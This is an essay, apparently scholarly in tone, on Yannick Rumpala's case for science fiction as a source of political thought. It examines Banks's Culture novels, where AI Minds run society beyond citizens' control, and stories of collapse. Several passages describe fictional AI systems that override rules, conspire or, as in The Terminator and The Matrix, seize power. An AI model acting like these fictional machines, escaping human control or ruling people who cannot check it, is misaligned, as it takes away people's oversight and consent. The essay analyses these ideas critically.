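# Yannick Rumpala's case for science fiction as a resource for political thought

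## The argument: fiction as a thought experiment for politics

Yannick Rumpala is a French political scientist who uses science fiction as material for political theory. According to Futuribles' author page *RUMPALA Yannick*, he is a lecturer at the University of Nice and a member of ERMES, a team that studies changes in Europe and its societies. He sits on the scientific committee of *ReS Futurae*, a journal of science fiction studies. He also works on sustainable development, and the magazine Architecture À Vivre lists his 2010 book on the subject.

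In the same year he set out his case for fiction in *Ce que la science-fiction pourrait apporter à la pensée politique* ("What science fiction could bring to political thought"), an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*. In 2012 he published an article in *Technology in Society* on Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a galactic civilisation that intelligent machines largely run. He restated the general argument in *Methodos* in 2015. In 2016 he published *Testing Out the Future through Science Fiction* in *Futuribles* and an article on stories of collapse in *Questions de communication*. He then published two books, *Hors des décombres du monde* (2018), on ecology, and *Cyberpunk's Not Dead* (2021).

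The study of politics has long been limited by the experiments it cannot run. Nobody can found a country just to see whether it works without money, or double the human lifespan to see what happens to inheritance, and history contains only the institutions that people actually tried. That leaves thought experiments, in which one supposes a situation that one cannot produce and reasons out what would follow from it. Philosophers usually do this in a paragraph or two. Rumpala claims that science fiction does it too, with a whole world and several hundred pages.

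### From a premise to a hypothesis

In *Que faire face à l'apocalypse ?*, Rumpala (2016) summarizes the idea as "Et si…" ("What if…") and refers readers to his 2010 and 2015 articles for the rest.

Rumpala's argument starts from the novum, the new element that sets a science-fiction world apart from the known one. The term comes from Darko Suvin, the critic who did most to connect the theory of the genre with political thought. Rumpala uses it to explain that science fiction interests him more than other genres because of what it adds that is radically original. A novum can be a machine, but it could also be a new way of choosing rulers. Rumpala remarked in 2010, however, that the changes in these stories primarily involve scientific innovation and its applications, which matters for one of the objections below.

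The world around the novum must also be consistent. *Enseigner la science-fiction dans ses perspectives politiques* (Pahlisch and Turin, 2023) quotes Suvin's definition, in which science fiction begins with a fictional hypothesis and develops it with "totalising" rigour. Telling a story demands much of this rigour. An essayist can propose abolishing money without working out the details, but a novelist who abolishes it must settle how a character gets lunch, who cooked it and what happens if she takes two portions.

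Once a fictional world is coherent, its writer can work out what follows from it. In 2010, Rumpala called the result *champs d'expériences*, a phrase that is hard to translate because *champs* means "fields" but *expériences* can mean both "experiments" and "experiences". He describes these fields as a way to develop questions about social change and follow them to their logical consequences. They let people talk about deep transformations, and specifically about the paths these could take.

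The theorist takes the last step, which Rumpala describes with Michel Foucault's term "to problematise", meaning to bring something into the play of true and false and so make it an object for thought. Readers can then argue about an arrangement they took for granted, and a political theorist can treat the novelist's supposition as a hypothesis to extend, narrow or reject. In *Littérature à potentiel heuristique pour temps incertains*, Rumpala (2015) makes the same argument to readers worried about a highly uncertain present. He asks how people can regain a hold on what is in the making, and answers that science fiction provides relevant material that scholars can tailor to their own inquiries. The word "heuristique" in his title limits the claim, because a heuristic device helps scholars find questions and hypotheses but does not prove them.

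For example, William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) imagines a society saturated with computing, where people work, trade and steal in a worldwide network. The story needs someone who lives off the network, so Gibson invents a data thief. It also needs something to go wrong for him, so employers he has cheated damage his nervous system until he can no longer connect. This plot device is also a punishment that private parties impose without a trial, and it takes away the thief's livelihood and most of what he cares about. The situation makes it easy for a political theorist to ask questions that Gibson does not answer, such as whether access to a network might become a condition of citizenship, and who would then have the right to revoke it.

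The example also shows why Rumpala does not read such stories as predictions. *Neuromancer* has pay phones but no mobile phones, which would count badly against it as a forecast but does not affect the question about exclusion. The claim in a thought experiment is that if one thing happened, another would probably follow. That claim can be sound even if the first thing never happens, and a lucky guess about gadgets does nothing to support it. Rumpala's wording is also conditional, since he writes of trajectories that changes "could" follow. In the Cité des sciences' *Les récits futuristes peuvent-ils…* he describes the motor of the genre as a displacement in space and time that lets people project themselves into a universe other than their own. On this view, the genre depends on distance from the present, which a story that only predicted next year correctly would mostly lack.

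Hans Jonas had reached a similar idea three decades earlier. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher sought an ethics for technologies whose effects reach far into the future. He thought that people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. For Jonas, the serious side of science fiction lies in well-documented thought experiments whose vivid results can help with that discovery. Such experiments require a writer who knows something about both the technology and people, and plenty of science fiction would not meet that standard.

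### Is the invented politics any good?

Verpoorten (1992), in *Science, scientisme et science-fiction*, a degree thesis in political science at the Catholic University of Louvain, looked for unfamiliar political arrangements in science fiction and found hardly any. Galactic empires closely resembled Rome or Persia. Their rulers worry about collecting taxes and garrisoning conquered regions, with laser pistols in place of bows and hyperspace in place of Roman roads. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* caricatures the Soviet system so transparently that some critics thought he could have written an essay. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951), power passes from aristocrats to a priesthood that venerates atomic energy and then to merchants, which Verpoorten reads as a remake of the Christian era. Even psychohistory, Asimov's invented science for calculating the course of whole societies, seemed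 to Verpoorten an improved version of existing theories of political forecasting. Verpoorten concluded that science fiction lags behind political reality, which is often richer than anything in the genre.

This is a problem for Rumpala's argument because, if novelists mostly copy old regimes, a theorist would do better to read history, where those regimes are documented in archives.

The way Verpoorten chose the books weakens the finding somewhat. Verpoorten acknowledges in the thesis having picked them by wandering between library shelves, with some preference for anthologies. Such a sample can show what the genre was typically like, but that is not quite what Rumpala needs to know, because someone looking for hypotheses can tolerate a low average as long as a few of the suppositions are good. Verpoorten even records an exception, Philip K. Dick's *Solar Lottery* (1955), in which a random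 device picks the ruler of the world. Choosing rulers by lot is a live topic in democratic theory, so finding one such book may be worth reading many others about empires.

Later writers have added to the exceptions. Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) invents an institution with no equivalent in the empires of antiquity, a body set up under Article 16 of the Paris climate agreement. Bontems (2025), in *À propos du Ministère du futur de Kim Stanley Robinson*, describes its job as defending all living creatures, present and future, that cannot speak for themselves. IWEPS's *La prospective est-elle de la science-fiction ?* points to the French publisher La Volte, which has commissioned volumes of stories on public health, work and the future of human rights.

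Verpoorten's reading of the books is also open to doubt. Knupp (2025), in *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on governance in science fiction, takes the same *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an example of a writer offering an alternative form of governance. Both readings have some merit. The party, the leader cult and the purges come from Stalin's Russia, but Newspeak, a language the regime cuts down until no words for dissent remain, is much more Orwell's own invention, and it is the part a theorist can use. A reader who asks only which real regime a fictional one resembles will always find one, and will tend to ignore whatever does not match. *Political speech in fantastical worlds* similarly criticizes international relations scholars for relying on reductive analogies when they write about the genre, and argues for treating science fiction as part of the hinterland of political theory.

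Isabelle Stengers, a Belgian philosopher of science, would see a strength in what the complaint treats as a weakness. In a text from the Brussels arts organisation Constant, she recalls the opening of the film *Alien*, set aboard a commercial transport ship with a badly paid and exploited crew. Humans have conquered the stars but society has not changed, which she finds much more interesting. An old institution in a new setting can itself be a hypothesis, in this case that wage labour might survive interstellar travel. This defence needs a little care, because it could excuse any amount of lazy writing. It works for *Alien* because the film shows the contrast between the ship and the crew's pay. We learn nothing about whether monarchy would last from a galactic emperor who exists only because the author needed one.

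Verpoorten kept studying the genre but moved from particular hierarchies to the diffuse power of science and the belief in uninterrupted progress that Verpoorten found running through the stories. This brings the thesis rather close to Rumpala, who remarks that fictional changes start from scientific innovation. If the premise is usually technical, then the politics worth reading for will be in how the new technique changes who can command whom, and seldom in a ready-made constitution. But Verpoorten treats the stories as evidence of how people already think about science, while Rumpala wants to use them to reason about societies that do not exist yet.

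### Who decides how the story ends

The word "experiment" raises a harder problem, because a novelist decides what happens. A chemist can mix two liquids and get a result she did not expect, but if an anarchist commune flourishes in the last chapter of a novel, it does so because the author wanted it to. Readers may therefore wonder whether they have learned anything about communes from it.

The best thought experiments do not have this defect. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fall faster, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The contradiction follows from the premise, so Galileo could not have chosen a different result. Fiction about societies almost never constrains its author in this way. Pahlisch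 and Turin give two examples, which they admit are caricatures. A class that reads Michel Houellebecq's *The Possibility of an Island* will probably notice a posthumanity too individualist to organise itself as a community, while a class that reads Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* will probably conclude that social organisation is conceivable only on a communal basis. If two laboratories reported such conflicting results, somebody would have to explain the discrepancy, but these conclusions differ only because Houellebecq and Le Guin disagree.

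Writers also don't always fully control what their stories convey. Pahlisch and Turin draw on the critic Aaron Santesso, who traces plots and motifs from pulp magazines published before the Second World War into much later science fiction, including work by writers with a progressive reputation. These motifs include born leaders, supermen and supposedly inferior races to exterminate, and writers often pass them on without meaning to. A strong leader may therefore save the colony because such plots sold magazines in the 1930s, and a theorist who took the rescue as a finding about leadership would be badly misled.

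Rumpala's best reply is that the story supplies only the set-up, not a result, and the reader runs the experiment by asking at each turn whether this consequence follows from that premise. His last step, in which the theorist takes over the hypothesis and works on it, already implies this. A novel may hold few surprises for its author, though plenty of novelists would dispute that, but it can easily surprise a political scientist whose theory does not cover the case it presents. The clash between Houellebecq and Le Guin then becomes useful, because a reader can compare the two novels to look for the assumptions about human wants that lead to such different societies, and can argue about those assumptions with evidence from outside fiction. The comparison cannot show which society is more likely.

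Descombes (2022), in *De l'avantage (ou non) de définir la science-fiction (comme expérience de pensée)*, goes further and proposes to define the whole genre through the thought experiment. The title is a response to an essay by the critic John Rieder on whether science fiction is worth defining, and the definition aims to avoid the main pitfalls that Rieder raised. Descombes makes the thought experiment the characteristic feature of the genre's "promise", a notion from the media scholar François Jost that concerns what an audience may expect. If readers expect a science-fiction novel's consequences to follow from its premise, they can fault an author who cheats, which puts some limit on the author's freedom. The limit is soft, since readers forgive a great deal if the story is exciting. Defining the genre by its promise also leaves room for works that fail to keep it, which seems right.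 The empires that bored Verpoorten can still count as science fiction. A stricter definition would have excluded them, and the claim that science fiction performs thought experiments would then be true by stipulation and therefore useless.

### What other scholars made of it

Those who have responded to Rumpala are mostly scholars of literature and culture writing in French. Ray (2017), reviewing *D’Asimov à Star Wars*, a collection on politics in science fiction edited by Isabelle Lacroix and Karine Prémont, names his 2010 article among the few that opened the subject. She borrows his idea that the genre, taken as an exploration, can carry "collective reflexivity", a society's thinking about its own situation. She regrets that the collection, whose contributors come from fields such as political science, ethics and engineering, mentions his article only in a footnote.

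Forêt (2026), in *Quand les chercheurs se font écrivains de science-fiction*, places Rumpala within a longer history of social scientists who turn to the genre. Most make what Forêt calls a "theoretical" use of it, drawing examples and thought experiments from fiction but still writing as academics. Forêt's examples include Rumpala's 2018 book and Jean Baudrillard on J. G. Ballard's *Crash*. Others make a "methodical" use and write the fiction themselves. The sociologist Henri Mendras, who had announced the end of the French peasantry in 1967, tried to work out what would come after it in foresight articles, ran into the limits of the form, and in 1979 published a novel instead. The novel is written as a report by an envoy from an invented Asian country who tours a France of village co-operatives, where everybody shares the manual and intellectual work. Mendras could design his world around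 the exact question he had, which Rumpala cannot do because he reads other people's novels. But Mendras also decided how his own thought experiment came out, which a theorist reading someone else's novel does not.

Pahlisch and Turin, who teach in Lausanne, call Rumpala perhaps the main French representative of the view that science fiction enlarges political thought, but they doubt how far it does so. They argue that readers of fiction knowingly share in a pretence, whereas a political proposal cannot win people over while its pretence shows. They also find it hard to see how hypotheses from novels would ever become decrees or laws. I think this objection misses Rumpala's argument, because a heuristic succeeds once it gives somebody a better question, whether or not legislation follows. Their doubt does lead them to the interesting idea that the genre's political value lies less in what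 readers learn than in the experience of reading, which temporarily lifts people out of their assigned social roles.

Pahlisch and Turin apply this idea to teaching. One reading strategy they recommend is a thought experiment for sixteen-year-olds, in which pupils ask what they would do in a character's place, for instance among the people of Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, who have no fixed sex. They also want pupils to compare the fictional political system with the one they live under, and to say what they think of the difference. Pupils may need some persuading, since in a survey that Pahlisch and Turin cite, three quarters liked science fiction and a third read it, but very few thought it belonged in French lessons.

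## A single case: government by machines in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels

Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, applied this way of reading to a single series, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. He uses them to examine what role artificial intelligences might play in a community and what political effects they might have. He calls the fiction a "heuristic support", so he claims no more for it than in his general articles. The series suits him because machines run nearly all public business in the Culture, and Banks wrote about the results for twenty-five years.

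Banks (1954–2013) was a Scottish novelist who published nine Culture novels, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), as well as a novella and some stories. He told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him by email for a doctoral thesis, that he invented the Culture in the 1970s to solve a plot problem. He wanted one of his characters, a superb warrior, to be on the side of the good guys, so the man needed an employer that was basically decent but willing to use him for dirty work. Banks also found British science fiction of the time rather miserable and American science fiction too right-wing, and he wanted the American optimism without the politics.

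### Who decides, and who can refuse

Banks (1994) gives the fullest description of the civilisation outside the novels in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an online essay. The Culture has some thirty trillion people and began about nine thousand years earlier as a federation of ships and space habitats. Factories run themselves, nobody has to work, and people normally live for three and a half to four centuries. Most of them live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across. Each ring has a Hub at its centre, where an artificial intelligence runs, or helps to run, transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications. This is often one of the Minds, the most powerful intelligences in the Culture. Every starship also has a Mind. The ships do not need the humans or drones (independent machines about as clever as humans) on board, and Banks describes the status of both as "somewhere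 between passengers, pets and parasites".

Banks nevertheless writes that the Culture has no laws, and describes no government. Rumpala describes it as a civilisation founded on anarchist principles, in which machines do most of the work of running the community and the population is free for spiritual or enjoyable pursuits. In the first part of his article, he argues that the novels raise political questions for any society that relies heavily on highly evolved machines. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, highlights Rumpala's discussion of how sentient machines fit into the Culture's collective life.

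One such question is whether the Culture really has no rulers. Banks says that the Plates, the huge slabs of land and sea that make up an Orbital, often have their own guidelines on how much air travel is appropriate. Suppose a resident who dislikes the noise wants to halve the flights over her Plate. She can call a ballot, because almost anyone may propose a vote on any issue at any time. Every human or machine that can reasonably claim to be affected then gets one vote. Since an Orbital can hold billions of people and has only one Hub, the Hub's vote has little effect on the result.

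But the Hub is also the Orbital's switchboard, library and general information point. The residents will probably learn from the Hub how fewer flights would affect their journeys, and they will argue about it over a network it helps to run. If the proposal passes, the Hub or another supervisory machine will usually carry it out and monitor it, while humans serve by rota, mostly as liaison officers. The Hub never overrules anybody here, but it could still get its way by predicting terrible delays, and the residents would struggle to check the prediction without its help. Banks says the Culture strictly follows a rule that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. This rule keeps out ambitious humans but doesn't exclude a Mind that has enormous power and no particular ambition.

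If the vote passes and a keen pilot ignores it, she has broken no law, but her neighbours may publish sarcastic stories about her and stop inviting her to parties. The Culture physically restrains only violent people. It offers a murderer treatment and assigns him a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. If the pilot can't bear the new guideline, she can move. In *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth?*, Binder emphasises this freedom. Votes settle what the community does, but individuals and whole groups may always leave, as the pacifists did when the Culture voted to fight the Idirans, a religious empire.

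However, the pilot would probably move to another Orbital with another Hub, or to a ship with a Mind. If she left the Culture altogether, she would lose its technology, and Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, would supervise her arrival in her new home. She can therefore refuse a decision or a particular Mind fairly easily, but she would have to give up a great deal to avoid living under Minds at all.

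Nobody in the Culture holds an office from which to give orders and punish disobedience, so in that sense it has no rulers. But if a Hub decided to ignore the residents, they would have no obvious way to stop it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, the people of the Culture look rather like the slaves of very kind masters. Pettit's remedy is to let people contest and check the power others have over them, through means such as courts and elections. But the residents already have votes and free information, and only another Mind could audit a Mind's reasoning.

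A reading of the Culture novels can establish, for example, that political theorists have written a lot about rulers who abuse a position somebody else could fill, but much less about administrators who behave well and whom no citizen could replace or even understand.

### What the anarchists had not planned for

In the second part of his article, Rumpala compares the Culture's supposed founding principles with anarchist thought. He finds that the two correspond, but that the challenges in the novels have "in a way outdistanced" the various anarchist currents.

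The correspondence is clearest in Banks's argument about space. A state can besiege a rebellious town on a planet, but rebels on self-sufficient ships can leave, and a state that destroys them also destroys whatever it hoped to get from them. The people on each ship depend on one another and on the same life support, so Banks expects them to share. He sums this up as "socialism within, anarchy without". Nineteenth-century anarchists who wanted federations of self-governing communities would have recognised most of it. *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism* (2008), a critique from an explicitly anarchist perspective, places the novels in a long shared history of anarchism and science fiction, but puts Banks nearer the political centre.

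An anarchist text written in 1871 helps explain how machines could go beyond the theory. In *God and the State*, Mikhail Bakunin said he was happy to defer to a bootmaker about boots, but he would consult several experts, compare their opinions and keep his right to criticise them. He could also expect others to defer to him on something else, because no one could master every field. Everybody would direct and be directed in turn, so nobody would be permanently in charge.

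A Mind can do nearly everything better than any human, so humans defer to Minds and not the reverse. Bakunin considered something similar, a society under laws made by an academy of the most learned scientists. He rejected it because human science is always imperfect, because people who obeyed rules they revered but did not understand would sink to the level of animals, and because power would corrupt the scientists. Banks mostly removes the worries about ignorance and corruption by making the Minds immensely knowledgeable and hard to corrupt. The worry about blind obedience remains, and it is uncomfortably close to Banks's own remark about pets.

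An anarchist could reply that the Minds are members of the community and not a government above it. The Culture gives all sentient machines full citizenship, and in any group some people are cleverer than others. This argument is fairly convincing for the drones, but much less so for a Hub, on which billions of people depend for their transport and much of their information. In a comment on The New Atlantis' *ambiguous utopia 2*, a reader called the Culture a sort of "computer-aided" anarchy and linked to a January 2010 post on Rumpala's blog. The label somewhat understates the machines' role, since an architect who uses computer-aided design still decides what to build, while people in the Culture often only assist the machines.

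Roberts asked Banks about a story told by Banks's friend Ken MacLeod, in which workers used pocket calculators to find out when their employer was cheating them on pay. Banks thought he had seen this in the 1970s at the building site for Inverkip power station, where he was a clerk handling pay and bonuses. The calculator made workers more powerful because they could use it to check the boss's sums, but the Culture's citizens have no way to check the machines they rely on. Banks told Roberts that technology in the Culture is "absolutely at the command of the humans", but he immediately added drones and Minds to those in command. By technology he meant only the machines that do not think or feel, so his answer leaves open whether humans or Minds have more power.

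### Why the Minds are kind

The novels cannot show that very capable machines would be benevolent, because Banks chose to make them so. He did give reasons for this choice. He thought that people might be able to design artificial intelligences to be cooperative. In the Culture, machines have long since taken over the design work and, within broad limits, design new intelligences to want to live, to experience things and to understand, and to enjoy existing. Banks also argued that such a mind would not fill the universe with copies of itself, because it would find the result boring.

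None of these desires is for anyone else's welfare. Curiosity might keep the Minds from destroying humanity, but it wouldn't necessarily keep them from harming people, just as an entomologist fascinated by beetles still kills them for study. Banks allows that a few machines turn out badly, and he lets them choose between cooperative redesign, a more limited role and a form of exile. Presumably other machines have to notice the problem. Binder adds that several sinister plots in the novels come from conspiracies of "hawkish" Minds, which believe they are acting for the Culture's good. When Banks talked to Roberts about our own future, he hoped that people might "possibly" invent artificial intelligences more decent than themselves, but he thought it was too early to debate what such machines would be like.

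The assumption that the machines are kind is still useful to a theorist. In a story about hostile machines, the humans are too busy surviving to question how they are governed. Banks's kind machines let a reader ask whether anything is wrong with being governed well by rulers you cannot remove. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, thinks so, and fights for the Idirans partly because machines run the Culture. But a theorist who used the novels to recommend such a government would be relying on the machines' kindness, which Banks could invent without showing how to achieve it.

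### Back on Earth

In the third part of his article, Rumpala aims to connect the novels more concretely with developments already visible today. He points to the computerisation and automation of technical systems, which seem to be entering more and more social processes and the ways societies regulate them.

One example is the slap-drone, which the philosopher Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, considers a plausible extrapolation from the ankle monitors that courts already use. Heath argues that if a drone can prevent any further crime, a society no longer needs a criminal justice system. The state then loses one of its central functions, which is part of why the Culture can be anarchist. Heath thinks most science fiction fails to work through such consequences, and complains, much as Verpoorten did, about futures that are thinly disguised versions of imperial Rome.

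Fewer courts do not necessarily mean less government. A society that replaced its judges with machines that prevent offences could leave people with fewer chances to refuse than before. An ankle monitor reports to officials, who must decide what to do, and the wearer can argue with them, whereas a slap-drone simply stops him. Similarly, a driver taking an injured child to hospital can break a speed limit and explain herself to a judge later, but not if a device prevents her car from exceeding the limit.

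Leaving is also harder on Earth. Binder points out that states have divided up all the land, so people can leave one state's territory only by entering another's, while Banks's dissenters have a galaxy to choose from. Anyone who borrows the Culture's institutions for a planet therefore has to do without the easy exit that made them look acceptable.

Binder draws a more hopeful lesson about machines. In January 2015 Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter with the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Binder likens this to the view of conservatives who doubt that people can use their freedom well, and sees Banks as extending the liberal answer from humans to machines. The comparison works for a reader of the novels, who knows that most Minds are decent. But the signatories didn't know whether the systems they were worried about would be decent,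 and people can insist on control until they know this without being hostile to freedom.

### One series, several theories

Rumpala compares the Culture with anarchism, but other scholars have fitted the same novels to quite different theories.

Heath uses the novels to think about how cultures compete. A culture usually helps its society function. For example, a society under constant military threat celebrates martial virtues, and one that depends on cooperation condemns laziness. Heath argues that as countries converge on markets and bureaucracies, those institutions take over more of this role, and cultures increasingly compete on how well they spread. Banks continues the trend until technology has solved every practical problem. The most contagious culture then wins, and the Culture is very contagious because it offers endless parties, sex and drugs. The Minds, which Heath calls a "benevolent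 technocracy of AIs", matter to this argument mostly because they take care of everything else.

Binder sees the Culture as a liberal order, and begins with George Orwell's 1940 review of *Mein Kampf*. Orwell warned that people want more than comfort and safety, and that Hitler had understood this better than the progressives. The Culture has ended poverty and discrimination, so any difficulties it still has must come from liberalism itself. For instance, Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, is a brilliant player who is bored because nothing he can win or lose matters. He finds what he is missing in a cruel empire that uses a game to settle people's rank. Binder answers that a liberal society can allow danger and sacrifice as long as people choose them freely.

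Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, checks the Culture against six features of communism that the political theorist Bertell Ollman collected from Marx and Engels. Damnjanović finds five of them, including the end of private property and of the state. The sixth, that people act mainly with and for one another, is missing because the Culture is extremely individualistic. Damnjanović also repeats earlier scholars' labels for the Culture, which range from "anarcho-communist" to "liberal empire" and "totalitarian".

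There is a case for the last of these. Contact has a branch for spying and dirty tricks, Special Circumstances, which breaks the Culture's own moral rules when it expects to do more good than harm. A reader could easily conclude that administrators who are clever enough are entitled to ignore the rules, and that citizens lose little by losing control over such administrators. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of Banks's kind, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club, which does little to ease this worry. Damnjanović finds both baffling given the novels' politics.

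When Roberts told Banks that some critics saw the Culture as a libertarian ideal, Banks asked which part of having no money or private property they had missed, and called its people "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". That answers the libertarian reading, but abolishing money does not make a Mind accountable to anyone. His better defence is that the Culture has to prove with statistics that its interventions generally do good, and that it admits mistakes such as the civil war it causes in *Look to Windward* (2000). This is more than many real governments do, but it is still a weak check if the interveners also keep the statistics.

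Rumpala uses the Culture novels to find out where anarchism has trouble. Other readers have fitted the series to liberalism, communism and a theory of cultural contagion, which may suggest that it would fit anything. That would ruin his method if he offered the novels as evidence for anarchism, but the rival readings help with his actual purpose. Their labels differ far more than their descriptions of who governs. Binder calls the Minds "de-facto rulers", Heath calls them a technocracy, and Damnjanović gives them the work of coordination that would remain after the state had gone. Neither Marx nor Bakunin planned for such administrators, so each reader has to stretch a theory to include them, and the places where it stretches are worth a theorist's attention.

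A bigger problem is that the readers don't always start from the same premises. Banks's essay gives every citizen one vote. Binder says that votes are weighted by sentience, which favours the Minds, although humans get extra weight in human matters. Damnjanović notes that *Excession* (1996) somewhat undermines the picture of democratic decisions. In the ballot about aircraft noise, equal votes would let the residents win, while votes weighted by sentience might let the Hub defeat them, unless noise counted as a human matter. A theorist can get either result by choosing a passage that supports it, and so ought to say which passage supplies the rules. Even then, every version relies on Minds that Banks made mostly decent, so his writing doesn't show how the same institutions would cope with worse ones.

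## Many works read together: collapse, cyberpunk and machine takeover

A theorist who reads only Banks encounters only his machines, most of which are kind. Rumpala read much more widely for *Que faire face à l'apocalypse ?*, his 2016 article on collapse, which draws on stories where a war, a virus or a computer has brought down a civilisation. He thought such stories had nearly saturated people's sense of the future, and asked whether political thought could learn anything from their pessimism.

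Rumpala studied French and English works, mostly books, with some films. He found them through databases such as nooSFere and Quarante-Deux, two French sites that promote science fiction, and a research database at Texas A&M University. Earlier scholars' catalogues of fictional disasters also guided his choice. He favoured stories set in a more or less near future and left out alternate history because it rewrites the past. He first describes the works' visions of collapse, then sorts out what functions they could serve, and finally examines the "powers to act" (*puissances d'agir*) in them, meaning what people can still do, alone or together, in a ruined world.

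Rumpala calls his corpus "open" and gives neither the number of works nor a selection rule that would lead another scholar to the same ones. Such a corpus is adequate for collecting ideas, but it can't establish his claim that a growing share of science fiction depicts worlds doomed to apocalypse or dystopia, especially if some of the works came from catalogues of apocalypses.

The share also depends on what one measures it against. Debeaux's *Peut-on faire confiance aux utopies de l'effondrement ?* opens by observing that publishers bring out many apocalyptic novels, but that these remain a minority with a small circulation or a place in minor genres such as science fiction. Both claims could be true, since disaster could dominate science fiction and still be rare in the rest of literature.

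Other scholars work from fixed lists of works. Houlmont and Dozo (2020), in *The evolution of cyberpunk realia in video games*, name about a hundred games, more than half of them from the 1990s and only six from the 2000s. Michaud (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle et science-fiction*, uses about forty films to trace how hostile, friendly and ambivalent portrayals of artificial intelligence have changed since the 1960s. Readers can check such a list for missing titles and redo the count, but the proportions still depend on how the scholar compiled it.

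### From the bomb to the computer

Rumpala finds that fictional disasters reflect the anxieties of their time. Nuclear war dominated after 1945, overpopulation became prominent in the late 1960s with novels such as John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar*, and pollution and climate followed. Some of his best evidence comes from adaptations, because the plot stays roughly the same while the cause of the disaster changes. In Richard Matheson's novel *I Am Legend* (1954), a mysterious epidemic of vampirism has spared only the hero. In the 2007 film, scientists cause the epidemic by altering a virus to treat cancer. The French comic *Le Transperceneige*, about the last humans on a train crossing a frozen world, appeared in the early 1980s, when the public hardly discussed the greenhouse effect. In Bong Joon-ho's film version, *Snowpiercer* (2013), a failed attempt to engineer the climate caused the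 cold.

In these newer versions, people cause the disaster themselves, sometimes while trying to prevent another one. Rumpala takes this as a sign that faith in progress has weakened, and he reads the stories as being about how little control societies have over change. But studios also copy recent hits, so a run of similar films may reflect the film business more than public fears.

Stories of machine takeover belong to the same history. As computers and automation advanced, writers began to imagine artificial intelligences that wipe out all or part of humanity. Rumpala's main examples are *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), in which the survivors can only try to resist, in surroundings too devastated to offer much help. He adds that in *The Second Renaissance Part II* (2003), a short film set before *The Matrix*, humans cause part of the devastation themselves by darkening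 the sky to cut the machines off from solar power.

### Four functions

Rumpala then sets aside the purely nihilistic response, that everything is ruined and nothing matters, and classifies the others by reflexivity and reactivity. Reflexivity is how much a story makes its audience think about their own situation, and reactivity is how much it moves them to act.

| | Low reactivity | High reactivity |
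|---|---|---|
| **Low reflexivity** | Habituation | Alert |
| **High reflexivity** | Catharsis | Empowerment |

Habituation means that people get used to catastrophe. Cinema turns catastrophe into a spectacle that audiences consume like any other product, which some critics call "disaster porn". Rumpala worries that this could prepare people for a much worse life, and that repeated stories of collapse could make them want a strong state to protect them. He mentions Philip K. Dick's *The Penultimate Truth* (1964), in which people live in underground shelters and keep building robots because they believe a war is still going on above them. Only a minority knows that the war is over.

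An alert gets people to act without necessarily making them think hard. Rumpala connects it with Hans Jonas's "heuristic of fear", which builds on the idea that people learn what they value by imagining its loss. Jonas therefore thought people had a duty to imagine the worst distant effects of technology and to let themselves be moved by them. He also thought that if humanity's survival is at stake and forecasts conflict, the bad forecast should count for more. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), the last survivors of a nuclear war wait for the fallout to reach Australia. The novel seems to have worked roughly as Jonas described, since it and its 1959 film version apparently heightened public worry about the arms race.

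The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took Jonas further in 2002 with "enlightened catastrophism". He thought the main obstacle was that people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. His remedy is to treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future and work to prevent it. This sounds contradictory, because if the work succeeds, the supposedly fixed future never arrives. Dupuy therefore asks for an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent it, "barring an accident". The possibility of an accident keeps the disaster believable even while people are successfully avoiding it.

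Rumpala suggests that fiction can supply Dupuy's image. Fiction can certainly make the image repulsive, but making it credible is harder, and the two aims may conflict because the most horrible version of a disaster is often the least likely. Jonas also probably does not belong in the row for low reflexivity. He wanted people to take up this fear deliberately, after working out what could happen, rather than react automatically, as they would to a fire alarm.

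With catharsis, an audience faces something dark about its own society, feels better and changes nothing. Rumpala quotes Sébastien Jenvrin, who thinks that monsters, aliens and androids let people treat human violence as something outside themselves. The present also looks quite tolerable compared with a ruined planet. This would help explain how stories of doom can multiply while societies carry on as before. But comfort doesn't seem to require much thought, and relieved viewers may well have reflected less than alarmed ones.

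Empowerment (*capacitation*) requires both thought and action. The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that communities that discuss the evils threatening them could set off changes for the better. Frédéric Claisse and Pierre Delvenne add that once people find a dystopian future credible, they may become better at finding alternatives to it. Their example is *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which helped people argue about threats to privacy. Rumpala follows them in saying that this power perhaps comes less from the book than from what people do with it as it circulates.

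### One film in every cell

Rumpala mentions *The Terminator* only as an example of a fear and does not place it in his table, but his scheme is easy to apply to it. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and later sends a machine back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. Suppose four people watch the film.

One viewer has seen all the sequels, enjoys the explosions and vaguely assumes that the future will look like this, which is habituation. Another leaves frightened and signs a petition against armed robots without asking how such robots would start a war, so for her the film was an alert. A third recognises his own dependence on machines and feels relieved when a factory press crushes the killer, which is catharsis. The last viewer experiences empowerment: she wonders why anyone gave Skynet control of the missiles,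 and joins a group that wants a human decision before every launch.

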